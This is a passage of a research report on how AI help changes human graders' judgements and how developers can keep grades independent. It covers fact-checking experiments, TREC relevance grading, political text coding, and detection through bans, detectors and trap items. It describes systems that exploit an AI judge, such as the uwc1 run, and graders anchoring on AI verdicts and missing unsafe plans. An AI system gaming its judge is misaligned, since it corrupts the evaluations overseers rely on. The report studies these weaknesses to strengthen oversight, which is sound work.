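The same uncertainty affects a result that seems to show how much unaided graders overlook. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer checked the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of cases, the second reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers this poorly only 6 percent of the time.

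The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the critiques. The 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average. The answers also had no known correct rating, so reviewers may have marked down some good ones because of a convincing but false critique.

Even the known bugs don't represent all the errors a judge might make. People planted some of them, and McAleese and colleagues say these differ considerably from a model's natural mistakes. An earlier reviewer had already caught the natural bugs in their tests. Both sets therefore leave out the natural errors that people overlook, which are the strongest reason to give graders AI help.

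### Evidence and verdicts

AI help can give the grader evidence to check or a verdict to accept. In the coat example, a tool could show her the sentence in the shop's policy that allows returns for 30 days. She could then open the page, confirm that it is current and decide for herself that the answer is wrong. A tool that only displays "fail" gives her nothing to check. A critique is in between, since "the return period is wrong" implies a verdict but also shows her which detail to check.

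*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of help. The raters were crowd workers, who decided whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The researchers had trained a fact-checking model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, that divides a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotes, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. Because the model produces these parts separately, the researchers could show raters some and hide the rest.

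Three people trained in fact-checking rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The researchers read some of these verdicts themselves and found them very accurate. By this standard, the AI was right on 88 percent of the 1,918 sentences, and unaided crowd workers were right 75 percent of the time.

The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on only 60.5 percent of these, so they were a good test of whether people would accept its mistakes. The ten groups averaged 72 people each. One group worked without AI help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output.

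| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when AI was right | Raters' accuracy when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | Agreement with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% | 67% | 58% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79% | 64% | 73% | 62% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% | about 74% |

The last column, and the 45 percent, follow arithmetically from the other figures. (The agreement rates are slightly too high if many raters chose "can't confidently assess", which counted as a wrong answer.)

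If a developer used these ratings to test the fact-checker as an AI judge, unaided raters would put its accuracy at 58 percent, raters with quotes at 62 percent, and raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts at about 74 percent. Its real accuracy on the 280 sentences was 60.5 percent. The last group were slightly more accurate overall than the unaided raters, but they would have been much worse at estimating the judge's accuracy.

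The explanations did not help people notice when the AI was wrong. Showing raters only the AI's overall verdict and confidence also significantly reduced their accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong. Accuracy was lower too among raters who saw the verdict alone or the reasoning without a verdict, but not significantly. An explanation is partly an argument for the AI's conclusion, and raters seem to have found it persuasive even when the conclusion was wrong.

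Warnings and bonuses didn't solve the problem. The screen told raters that the AI's information could be misleading. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to people who got at least 80 percent right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still repeated its mistakes.

Another group saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This avoided over-reliance, but it also didn't help raters when the AI was right, and their overall accuracy was 65 percent. These raters had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

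### How strong the result for evidence is

The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts is better established than the benefit from showing quotes. The p-value was below 0.001 for the harm and 0.023 for the improvement in overall accuracy with quotes. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and if none of them worked, at least one comparison would still have a p-value that low by chance about one time in five.

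The benefit also disappeared when Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pool of workers, who had become more practised. Unaided raters were now right 74 percent of the time on the difficult sentences, about as often as the earlier group with quotes. Quotes no longer improved accuracy significantly. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, were right less often than unaided ones, at 70 percent.

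In this case, a developer could have got the same improvement by giving graders more practice instead of AI help. That may not be true for tasks where practice can't supply the missing knowledge, such as reviewing code that uses an unfamiliar library.

### Newer models, and fewer corrected errors

The DeepMind experiments used answers from late 2023 and early 2024. Two later studies tested help from newer models on a wider range of tasks, but these models suggested answers instead of supplying only evidence. Both studies took the correct answers from existing question sets.

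Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's own 37.7 percent. They improved by 17 points on questions the AI got right and by 5 points on those it got wrong. The 5-point gain could easily be chance, so the help didn't clearly make people better or worse at correcting the AI. The comparison used only 122 questions, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed majority votes instead of individual answers.

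A much larger study in October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* by Shi, Christ and colleagues, did find fewer corrections. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including tests of deception, bias and unsafe plans by AI agents. One form of AI help showed raters up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The other used Google's Gemini to divide the task into smaller questions and fill in answers in advance where the model was confident.

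The majority verdict of three people was right on 62.5 percent of items without AI help, 61.7 percent with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5 percent with Gemini's help. But on items that Sonnet had got wrong, seeing its suggestions lowered people's accuracy from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. On items that Gemini had got wrong, its help lowered their accuracy from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. So although Gemini's help improved accuracy overall, it prevented about four in ten of the corrections that unaided people would have made.

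Shi and colleagues call these observational comparisons, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the fall. Some of the reference answers may also have been wrong, since the study required only that at least 90 percent of a dataset's reference answers be right. People may therefore have been right to accept some of the AI answers that were counted as errors.

Shi and colleagues showed people several possible answers to help them notice when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong. They put the answers in random order and hid the model's ranking and confidence. When the top-ranked answer was wrong and another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time on a set of questions about lying, and 16 percent on a set about values. Choosing at random from three answers would have done better. People may have found the wrong answers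 plausible for the same reasons the model ranked them first, or the model may have given more convincing rationales for them.

The effect of help also varied by task. Both methods improved accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias and fairness. On a set of factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions, which it prepared without web search, lowered accuracy by 26 points.

People recognised 89.7 percent of detailed unsafe plans without help, compared with 81.2 percent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 percent with Gemini's. Their accuracy on safe plans improved with AI help. The drop on unsafe plans is especially relevant to AI judges that look for failures, because if a judge tends to miss unsafe plans, graders with this kind of help would be more likely to miss them too.

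These results support keeping unaided people as a check even when they are no more accurate than a model. People shared many of the models' mistakes, but fewer than a second model did. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for unaided people and a model, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini.

### What the tool doesn't show

Showing raters evidence is safer than showing them a verdict, but a person or an AI still has to select the evidence. In the DeepMind experiment, the quotes came from a version of the AI's output that had reached its overall verdict, so raters who couldn't see the verdict still read the material that had led to it. Even so, raters were right on 64 percent of the sentences the AI got wrong, slightly more often than without help.

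Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI's evidence may often have been sound even when its conclusion was wrong. If so, a person could read the quote correctly where the AI had misread it. Their experiment doesn't separate these cases from ones where the quotes were misleading, so it can't show what happens when the AI searches badly. Suppose the shop used to allow 60 days for returns, and the tool retrieves the old policy. The quote is genuine, but a conscientious grader who relies on it will pass the wrong answer. A judge that uses the same search system will probably make the same mistake.

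A tool that divides up the task can hide a problem in a similar way. Xu and colleagues tested a method in which GPT-5-mini split each item into smaller questions and people answered the ones it was unsure about. The method didn't improve accuracy on any of three sets of deception tests. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the questions covered the gardening advice but not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving deceptively, so people could have answered them all correctly without checking for deception.

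Critique models also leave things out. Saunders and colleagues used the same model to write summaries and criticise them, and expected it to detect the same mistakes in both roles. They found signs that it could sometimes detect that a summary was flawed without being able to describe the flaw. So when a passage gets no critique, a grader can't assume that it is sound, or even that the model detected nothing suspicious in it.

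She may also search less on her own. In the summary experiment, people with help reported about 50 percent more flaws in total than unaided people did. But they took roughly as many from the model as unaided people found, so they added only about half as many of their own. The model had probably already pointed out some of the flaws they didn't add, but others may have been flaws that only an unaided reader would have found.

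## Manual, assisted and automatic grading compared on the same material

AI help can change many individual grades without changing which system comes out best. The largest test of this comes from research on search engines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) every year since 1991. Research teams run their search systems on a shared set of queries, and trained NIST assessors grade the results. In 2024, NIST and the organisers of one TREC competition tried four ways of grading that relied on AI to different degrees. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

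### Four ways to grade search results

The systems searched 113.5 million short passages for answers to 301 queries from Bing's logs. A run is one system's results for all the queries, and the comparison covers 77 runs from 19 teams. For each query, the organisers pooled the top 20 passages from the runs, which gave about 330 different passages to grade. The grades ran from 0, for a passage unrelated to the query, to 3, for one dedicated to the query and answering it at least partly.

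The AI judge was UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of a method that Microsoft uses for Bing. It gives GPT-4o the query, the passage and the definitions of the four grades. The prompt tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and then return a single number.

In the fully manual process, assessors graded the whole pool for 27 queries without any AI. In the filtering process, UMBRELA graded the pool first and the organisers removed every passage it graded 0. Assessors then graded the remaining passages for 29 other queries without seeing UMBRELA's grades. The post-editing process used the same filter for 30 more queries, but assessors also saw the grades. They received the passages in groups, with a message such as "Here are all the passages that the LLM found to be highly relevant", and could change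 any grade. In the fully automatic process, UMBRELA graded all 301 queries and nobody checked the results.

The filter cut the assessors' reading by about 40 percent, but it also meant that neither assisted process could correct UMBRELA when it wrongly gave a relevant passage a zero.

### What AI assistance changed

Upadhyay and colleagues scored each run by how close to the top it placed the most relevant passages, and ranked the runs by their average scores. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of runs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

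| How people graded | Passages graded per query | Tau with UMBRELA, all queries together | Tau with UMBRELA, average for single queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 332 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Filtered, AI grades hidden | 188 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Filtered, AI grades shown | 195 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

A tau of 0.890 means that UMBRELA's grades and the unassisted assessors' grades put two runs in opposite order for only 5 or 6 percent of pairs. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA can replace manual grading when the goal is to rank systems in evaluations of this kind.

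Showing assessors the AI's grades did not bring the overall ranking any closer to UMBRELA's. Within single queries, however, tau was about 0.10 higher when assessors could see the grades than when the same filter was used but the grades were hidden (last column). Anchoring would produce such a difference, but the processes covered different queries, and the figures shifted by nearly as much when the researchers recalculated them on random subsets of the queries.

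The assessors were stricter than UMBRELA. On the fully manual queries, they gave a 2 or 3 to an average of 84 passages per query, compared with UMBRELA's 110. Of the passages UMBRELA gave a 3, the assessors gave 263 a 3 and 384 a 2. Upadhyay and colleagues think this is partly because the AI makes inferences that people consider unwarranted. For a query about the changes Marius made in the Roman empire, one passage described him through a series of clues without naming him. UMBRELA gave the passage a 3 and the assessor gave it a 0.

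Strictness isn't the same as accuracy, however. For a query about high cancer rates "on the east coast", an assessor gave a 3 to a passage about cancer in people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA gave it a 0, and the researchers agreed with that score.

Assessors who saw UMBRELA's grades changed some of them, lowering 182 passages from 3 to 2 and raising 75 from 1 to 3. But they lowered only about 30 percent of UMBRELA's 3s to a 2, while assessors in the fully manual process gave a 2 to about 43 percent of the passages UMBRELA graded 3. The two groups graded different queries, so anchoring may explain only part of the gap.

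Surprisingly, AI assistance in the study didn't bring people's rankings closer to the fully manual ranking than UMBRELA's ranking already was. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that paying people to work with the AI has no obvious benefit over using the AI alone. But the comparison could have missed a real benefit, because UMBRELA had graded the same 27 queries as the unassisted assessors, whereas the assisted assessors had graded other queries. Some systems do better on one set of queries than on another, which would lower the assisted rankings' agreement with the manual one but not UMBRELA's.

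### A larger shift in individual grades

A second study of the same competition shows a clearer effect on individual grades. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) examined systems that write an answer and cite a passage for each sentence. Human assessors and GPT-4o each judged whether the cited passage fully supported the sentence, partly supported it or didn't support it. For 22 queries the assessors worked from scratch, and for 14 others they saw GPT-4o's label.

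The assessors who worked from scratch gave the same label as GPT-4o 56 percent of the time, and those who saw its label did so 72 percent of the time. In the random-copying model described earlier, this increase would correspond to a copying rate of about 0.36, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.56 = 0.72. Some of the increase may instead come from the different queries, or from assessors who saw the label and corrected a real mistake of their own.

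Some evidence supports the more favourable explanation. Thakur and colleagues had another person carefully re-assess 537 randomly sampled pairs of sentences and passages. This person's labels agreed more with GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original assessors' (0.07). If GPT-4o was often right when the assessors were wrong, seeing its labels would have helped them. But both kappas are low, and a single extra grader can't settle which labels were correct.

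Despite all these disagreements over labels, the assessors and GPT-4o ranked the systems similarly, with a tau above 0.79.

### How rankings can match when grades don't

Suppose a company has three versions of its chatbot, and people grading without AI pass 80 percent of version A's answers, 70 percent of B's and 60 percent of C's. A rather poor AI judge passes 70 percent of the answers that these people pass and 40 percent of those they fail, regardless of version.

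| Version | Passed by people | Passed by judge | Same verdict from both | Passed by people who copy 40% of grades from judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 64% | 68% | 74% |
| B | 70% | 61% | 67% | 66% |
| C | 60% | 58% | 66% | 59% |

The judge agrees with people on only about two-thirds of the answers (kappa 0.28), but it ranks the three versions correctly because its error rates are the same for all of them. Its errors still shrink the gaps between versions from ten points to three. People could reliably distinguish A from B by grading fewer than 200 answers per version, whereas the judge would need roughly 2,000.

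The last column shows what happens if the graders copy a random 40 percent of their grades from the judge. Their agreement with it rises from 67 to 80 percent but the ranking stays the same, so a test that only compares rankings can miss a great deal of copying. TREC's stable rankings are therefore compatible with the large shifts found in labelling experiments. For example, Schroeder and colleagues measured a rise in GPT-4's F1 from 0.47 to 0.79 when workers saw its suggestions.

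Real judges can also produce a good ranking while assigning many wrong grades. In *UMBRELA*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) tested the tool on five earlier TREC competitions. Its kappa with the assessors was only 0.31 to 0.37 on the four-grade scale, but its tau was between 0.87 and 0.94. In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) gave the same prompt to FLAN-T5-large, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card. On the 2023 data, its kappa was 0.06, barely above chance, but its tau was 0.87, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4o. FLAN-T5-large was less stable, however, with a tau of only 0.72 on the 2020 data.

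The grades themselves still differed in the following year's competition. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), five groups submitted 36 sets of automatic relevance grades, and the best agreed with the human assessors at a rate of only 0.30 to 0.34.

Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants to know. A good ranking is enough to choose between versions A and C. But the company in the example also wants to know the pass rate, and the judge would give version A 64 percent when the true rate is 80 percent. To correct that figure, the company needs accurate grades on individual answers, and copied grades would leave part of the error uncorrected.

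### The best systems

The example works because the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every version. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) questions whether that holds for the systems researchers care about most.

Their first objection is that weak systems inflate tau. Any reasonable judge can tell a very bad system from a good one, and each such pair counts as an agreement. With only the top 20 systems, tau fell to 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors ordered about 24 percent of pairs differently. The run that UMBRELA ranked first was fifth by human grades.

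Some of this disagreement is expected, because the best systems have similar scores and small errors can swap their ranks. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that the rankings are based on only 27 queries and that chance may explain some of the differences. Two groups of human assessors might also disagree on many of these pairs, but NIST didn't have the budget for a second group, so the number is unknown. The drop in tau is still a problem for researchers who want to use UMBRELA to claim that a new system beats the best existing ones.

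Their second objection is that a system can exploit the judge. Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo submitted a run, uwc1, to demonstrate this. They collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then used it to compare the highest-graded passages in pairs to decide the final order. The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA, which also uses GPT-4o, but 28th under the human assessors' grades.

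In the chatbot example, this would be like a version D whose bad answers fool the judge unusually often. Suppose people pass 65 percent of D's answers, which puts it third of four. If the judge passes 60 percent of D's bad answers instead of 40, it passes 66.5 percent of D's answers overall, and D ranks first. If graders copied half their grades from the judge, the human ranking would now change too, with D edging past B into second place.

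Using an AI to order search results can be a legitimate way to improve them. The same team submitted another run, uwc2, in which a model graded and reordered the results of the organisers' baseline system. By human grades, uwc2 ranked fourth and the baseline ninth; by UMBRELA's, uwc2 ranked third and the baseline seventh. Developers have good reason to build AI judges into their systems, so a problem like uwc1's could arise without anyone intending to cheat.

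### Reranking every system with the judge

Dietz and colleagues simulated what would happen if everyone did this. They reordered the results in each run from the 2024 competition by UMBRELA's grades, keeping the original order among passages with the same grade. They then scored the reordered runs twice, once with the human assessors' grades and once with the UMBRELA grades used for the reordering.

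The reordered runs scored better by human grades, so UMBRELA is useful as part of a search system, but it no longer measured the results reliably. Twelve runs scored above 0.95 out of 1 by its grades, which suggests that they had almost no room for improvement, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human grades. Among the top 60 runs, the two sets of grades ranked 18 percent of pairs differently, up from about 8 percent before the reordering.

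The inflated scores are stronger evidence than the rankings. Reordering every run by the same grades makes the runs more alike and therefore harder to rank. The twelve runs with the highest UMBRELA scores were within 0.04 of one another by human grades, so even careful graders might disagree about their order. The most dramatic figure that Clarke and Dietz report, a tau of −0.40 among the top five runs, should be given little weight for the same reason. Five runs make only ten pairs, and seven of those were in opposite orders.

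The simulation also assumes that every system uses exactly the grades that will later determine its score. Real teams would use other models and prompts, so the effect would be weaker. Still, uwc1 shows that a team can gain from an AI's grades without having the official ones.

Researchers could see the inflation here because the human assessors had graded without UMBRELA. If the assessors had adopted many of its grades, the human scores would also have moved toward 0.95, and the reordered systems would have looked better than they were.

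### The answer key as a ceiling

Ian Soboroff of NIST, one of the researchers on the 2024 comparison, objects to AI grading on more general grounds. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) argues that finding relevant passages and grading their relevance are the same task, because both involve predicting whether a passage is relevant. Anyone who believed that a model was an excellent assessor would therefore use it as the search engine.

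So no system can score higher than the answer key used to grade it, since the key itself would get a perfect score if submitted as a run. A system that is better than the key has to differ from it somewhere, and each difference counts as a mistake. If GPT-4o produced the key, a newer model that finds a relevant passage GPT-4o had rejected will lose points for that correct answer. In the coat example, a judge working from a wrong return period of 60 days will mark down the first version of the chatbot that correctly says 30.

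Soboroff accepts that the same is true of human graders, who make mistakes and disagree. By this argument, even "super-human" scores on tests with human answer keys are measurement errors. But human performance is a sensible target and matching GPT-4o is not, because search engines are supposed to understand documents and users' needs as well as people do.

An imperfect key can still be useful despite the ceiling. The judge in the chatbot example would pass only 70 percent of a perfect chatbot's answers, but that chatbot would still rank first. The argument about the ceiling is strongest when systems improve on exactly the cases the judge gets wrong. That probably happens more often as systems get better, because a system that already gets the easy cases right can only improve on the hard ones. It also happens when systems contain the same model as the judge.

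In an experiment published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues replaced the assessors' grades with random picks from the pool, and some of the best systems appeared to be among the worst. Other researchers later explained that random picking had favoured passages that many systems had found. A system therefore lost points for finding good material that the others had missed.

A judge that has more information than the systems it grades can partly avoid the ceiling. Soboroff gives the example of a model trained on human grades for the same queries. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) considers another possibility, that the judge is too expensive to use as a search engine. But it notes that this protection fails if someone uses the judge to reorder a short list of results, as uwc1's designers did a year later.

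Soboroff also accepts some uses of AI in grading, such as a system that follows the assessor and looks for mistakes. He warns against having it ask the assessor "Did you mean 'relevant' instead?", because people tend to trust computers too much. If assessors accept such suggestions too readily, the human answer key will be partly limited by the model's ability, and the people using the key may not know it.

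### Human and AI coders on political texts

The TREC comparison doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed with each other, so it's hard to say whether an AI judge's disagreements with people are unusual. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides this measure for a different task, classifying political texts.

Three researchers, all PhD students, chose one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text was about taxes or contained negative campaigning, and drew 100 random texts for each question. They and 13 language models then classified all the texts using the same written instructions. The researchers worked separately, didn't discuss difficult cases and consulted no outside information. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April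 2026.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. On the seven questions where people agreed most, the average alpha was 0.61 between two people, and 0.47 to 0.64 between people and each model except Mistral 7B. On the other seven questions, it was 0.28 between two people, and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and those same models.

People and models also had trouble with the same texts. On the first seven questions, the models matched the third human coder 89 percent of the time on average when the other two agreed about a text, and 66 percent when they disagreed. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided those two coders. After the researchers clarified the instructions for one question, about whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and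 most of the recent models also agreed with people more.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that many disagreements come from unclear texts or instructions rather than model errors, and that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence. This seriously challenges the usual practice of counting every disagreement against the AI judge. Two features of the design weaken this result. The human coders had no training or practice, and the researchers say that a trained team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5 also helped draft the instructions from the original articles, which might have produced wording that is easy for models to follow. The researchers checked and revised the drafts, though, and found the same main results with the original, more detailed instructions from three papers.

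The study also included 165 crowd workers, who classified 20 texts each. Because some might have used AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and added several checks for bots and careless answers. These measures would not stop someone from photographing the screen or typing a short text into a chatbot. But probably few workers copied answers from the recent models, because the workers agreed with the three coders less than those models did. If most had copied from one of them, their agreement with the coders should have been about as high as the models'.

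The results support giving people a smaller role, but not removing them. A model could agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make different mistakes, such as getting one kind of text wrong every time. AI systems didn't write the texts, so the study couldn't test whether a judge favours text from related models or from systems built to get high grades from it.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend a procedure that keeps people involved. Researchers first classify a small random sample by hand to test the instructions. Ideally, several people then label some texts, and researchers exclude any model that agrees with these people much less than they agree with each other. People then concentrate on texts where the models disagree, which saves effort but could miss errors that all the models share.

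The step that decides which models are good enough depends on the human labels being independent. In the copying model described earlier, unassisted graders agree with each other more often than with the judge, but graders who copy at a rate of 0.4 agree more often with the judge. On the harder political questions, the recent models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. The coders worked without AI, so the models may have applied the instructions more consistently than any one person did. A developer who found the same pattern in grades bought from contractors couldn't tell whether the judge was unusually good or the contractors had been copying from it.

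## Keeping graders independent and testing whether they are

A developer who wants independent grades needs to try to stop graders from using AI and also measure how much they use it anyway, because no method researchers have tested prevents AI use completely.

The easiest precaution, as the experiments with witness statements suggest, is to record each person's grade before they see the judge's score, and to keep that grade. This prevents the developer's own software from influencing the grade, but graders can still open a chatbot in another window or on a phone.

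### Requests, bans and obstacles

The best trial of prevention is Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues' *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). In July 2023, the researchers randomly divided 720 workers on Prolific into nine groups and asked them to summarise a medical paper's abstract. A third of the workers were told nothing about AI. Another third read an indirect request for "human generated" responses in their own words. The rest read that they must not use ChatGPT or other AI models and that the researchers would be monitoring them. Within each third, some saw the abstract as ordinary text, some saw it as an image, and some had a page that disabled copying and pasting.

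The researchers used a text classifier to estimate how many summaries came from an AI:

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct ban | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A ban combined with an obstacle cut estimated AI use from 27.6 to about 16 percent. The indirect request had no clear effect. Each group had only about 80 people, so most of the figures could be off by four to seven percentage points, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

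Afterwards, the researchers asked the workers whether they had used AI and promised not to penalise them for saying yes. Of those who faced neither a ban nor an obstacle, 15.8 percent admitted it, compared with 3.0 percent of those who faced only a ban, although the classifier's estimate of AI use was barely lower with the ban. The ban may have done more to make people hide their AI use than to stop it. Even among the 31 workers with the strongest evidence against them, such as finishing faster than anyone could plausibly read and type, only 11 admitted using AI. A developer who bans AI and then surveys the graders could therefore greatly underestimate how much they use it.

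Disabling copy and paste also removes a clue that a worker used AI. In an earlier sample of 168 workers, the classifier attributed 55 percent of summaries to AI when the worker had copied text, and 9 percent when the worker hadn't.

Veselovsky and colleagues also found that the direct ban may have lowered the quality of the summaries. Among summaries that the classifier labeled human, the ban reduced the share of key terms that workers kept by 6.2 percent. Classifier errors may explain part of this drop. AI summaries kept more key terms than human ones, so any labeled human by mistake would have raised the average most in the groups without a ban.

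These obstacles would probably do less to protect grades today, because a grader has nothing to paste back and chatbots can now read images.

A ban with a severe penalty doesn't stop everyone either. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ICML randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to its total ban on AI and 912 to its policy allowing limited use. In a sample of the reviews, Pangram, a program that detects AI text, classified 48.2 percent of those written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4 percent under the other policy. In an anonymous survey, 165 of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban (22.5 percent) admitted using a language model, although ICML could have rejected their own papers for it. The survey excluded reviewers ICML had already caught.

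The ban did restrain some people. Of 609 reviewers who explained why they hadn't used AI, 62 percent mentioned the rules.

The second policy let reviewers use AI to understand papers and polish reviews, but many went further. In the survey, 36.5 percent of reviewers under this policy admitted at least one forbidden use, and 15 percent had asked a model for the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Another 41 percent had used one to check technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention. Those who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about the limits. If a developer lets graders use a chatbot "only to understand the answer", some of them will probably ask it whether the answer is right.

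### Monitoring, supervised rooms and pay

There seems to be no public trial of how much monitoring by screenshot, as at Outlier, reduces AI use.

The harm to privacy is easier to see. Many graders work at home on their own computers, where a random screenshot may show a stranger a private message, a bank balance or another client's confidential work. A webcam might catch someone using a chatbot on a phone, but it would also record the room and anyone who walks through it. Honest graders lose privacy too, and experts with other offers may leave.

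A developer could record only what happens on the grading page. Veselovsky and colleagues logged keystrokes only while the worker's browser was on the task. This is less intrusive but harder to interpret, because a grader who leaves the page for two minutes may be asking a chatbot or looking up the shop's returns policy.

Several people in the ICML survey suggested that conferences give reviewers an approved chatbot and log its use. If the graders of a gold set had one too, the developer could use the log to find the assisted grades and set them aside. Graders who wanted to hide their AI use would still use a different chatbot, but those who only wanted help would have less reason to.

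Supervised rooms are stricter. Graders work on the developer's computers, without phones, while someone watches. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest laboratory studies or supervised online sessions when genuine human input is crucial and other precautions aren't enough. Their advice is based on a survey of researchers rather than a test, but graders in a supervised room would have little opportunity to use a chatbot. Supervision is expensive, especially when the graders are specialists in different countries, so most developers could supervise only a sample of the work.

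Changing how graders are paid might reduce the temptation to use AI. A grader who earns a fixed sum per answer can raise her hourly income by using AI, and hourly pay removes that incentive unless the firm also sets a quota. The evidence that pay matters is mostly opinion. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, two of the 127 researchers who described the effects of AI text said that workers use AI less when they have the right incentives, such as fair pay and realistic time limits. But Veselovsky and colleagues paid £10 an hour and still found substantial AI use. Bonuses for accurate grades could even increase AI use if chatbots are usually right, because asking one would help a grader earn the bonus.

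### What text detectors can show

A developer can run an AI-text detector on any explanations that graders write, but detectors' accuracy figures can be misleading. In validation, at least 99 percent of the AI verdicts from the Prolific trial's classifier were correct, and it found at least 96.5 percent of the AI texts. But the validation texts came from the same two sources as the training texts, which were old human summaries and summaries the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. On the 720 workers' summaries, whose true origin was unknown, the classifier disagreed with the commercial detector GPTZero about 14.5 percent of the time.

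Velutharambath and colleagues conclude from more recent research that detectors become much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text or when the text is of an unfamiliar kind, and that mixtures of human and AI writing are even harder to classify. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 peer reviews in which five detectors frequently labelled human reviews as AI text because a model had polished them. A grader who judged an answer alone and then used a model to tidy up her English could be wrongly flagged and lose her job.

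Even a good detector will falsely flag many people if a developer uses it on enough of them. ICML received roughly 53,000 reviews under its ban, and if all of them had been honest, a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate would have flagged about 530. Cox reported that people who check OpenAI contractors' work may not use detectors, and the risk of such mistakes is a good reason for that rule.

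The ICML measurements also show how much estimates of AI use depend on the method. Under the same ban, phrases hidden in the PDFs exposed AI use in about 1.5 percent of reviews, 22.5 percent of surveyed reviewers admitted to it, and Pangram classified roughly half of the reviews it checked as AI-written or mixed. The three methods measure different things. The hidden phrases catch people who paste in an AI's review, the survey counts any use, and Pangram classifies reviews by their wording.

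Detectors may be more useful for estimating how much of a whole collection is AI text. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) models a body of reviews as a mixture of human and AI writing and finds the best-fitting proportions, with an average error below 5 percent. A developer could use such estimates to compare two contracting firms without accusing any individual.

None of this applies to a bare score, because a "pass" has no wording to analyse. The overall pattern of someone's labels may not reveal AI use either. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tested whether agreement within a group of annotators changes when a language model replaces one of them. The model was statistically equivalent to a person on MovieLens, a film dataset. The study couldn't establish equivalence on PolitiFact, a fact-checking dataset, but that falls well short of being able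 to identify the AI.

### Trap items

A trap item has a known correct grade that a common AI tool is known to get wrong. A developer mixes some into the ordinary work and counts how often graders give the AI's wrong answer. Suppose that unassisted graders get 15 percent of the traps wrong, and that graders copy an AI on 40 percent of items. They will give its wrong answer on every trap they copy and on 15 percent of the rest:

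0.4 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.49

The developer can work backwards from the 49 percent to the copying rate:

c = (0.49 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.40

With 200 grades on traps, chance would move this estimate by about eight points either way, assuming the 15 percent is exact. Judging one person would be much harder. If each grader gets ten traps and the developer investigates anyone who fails five or more, it will catch about 60 percent of those who copy at this rate. It will also investigate 1 percent of the honest graders, which is dozens of people in a workforce of thousands.

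The calculation depends on two assumptions that can easily fail. The table shows what happens if the true copying rate is always 40 percent but the developer keeps using the formula above.

| | AI wrong on traps | Unassisted graders wrong | All graders wrong | Calculated copying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traps work as intended | 100% | 15% | 49% | 40% |
| New AI gets half of them right | 50% | 15% | 29% | 16% |
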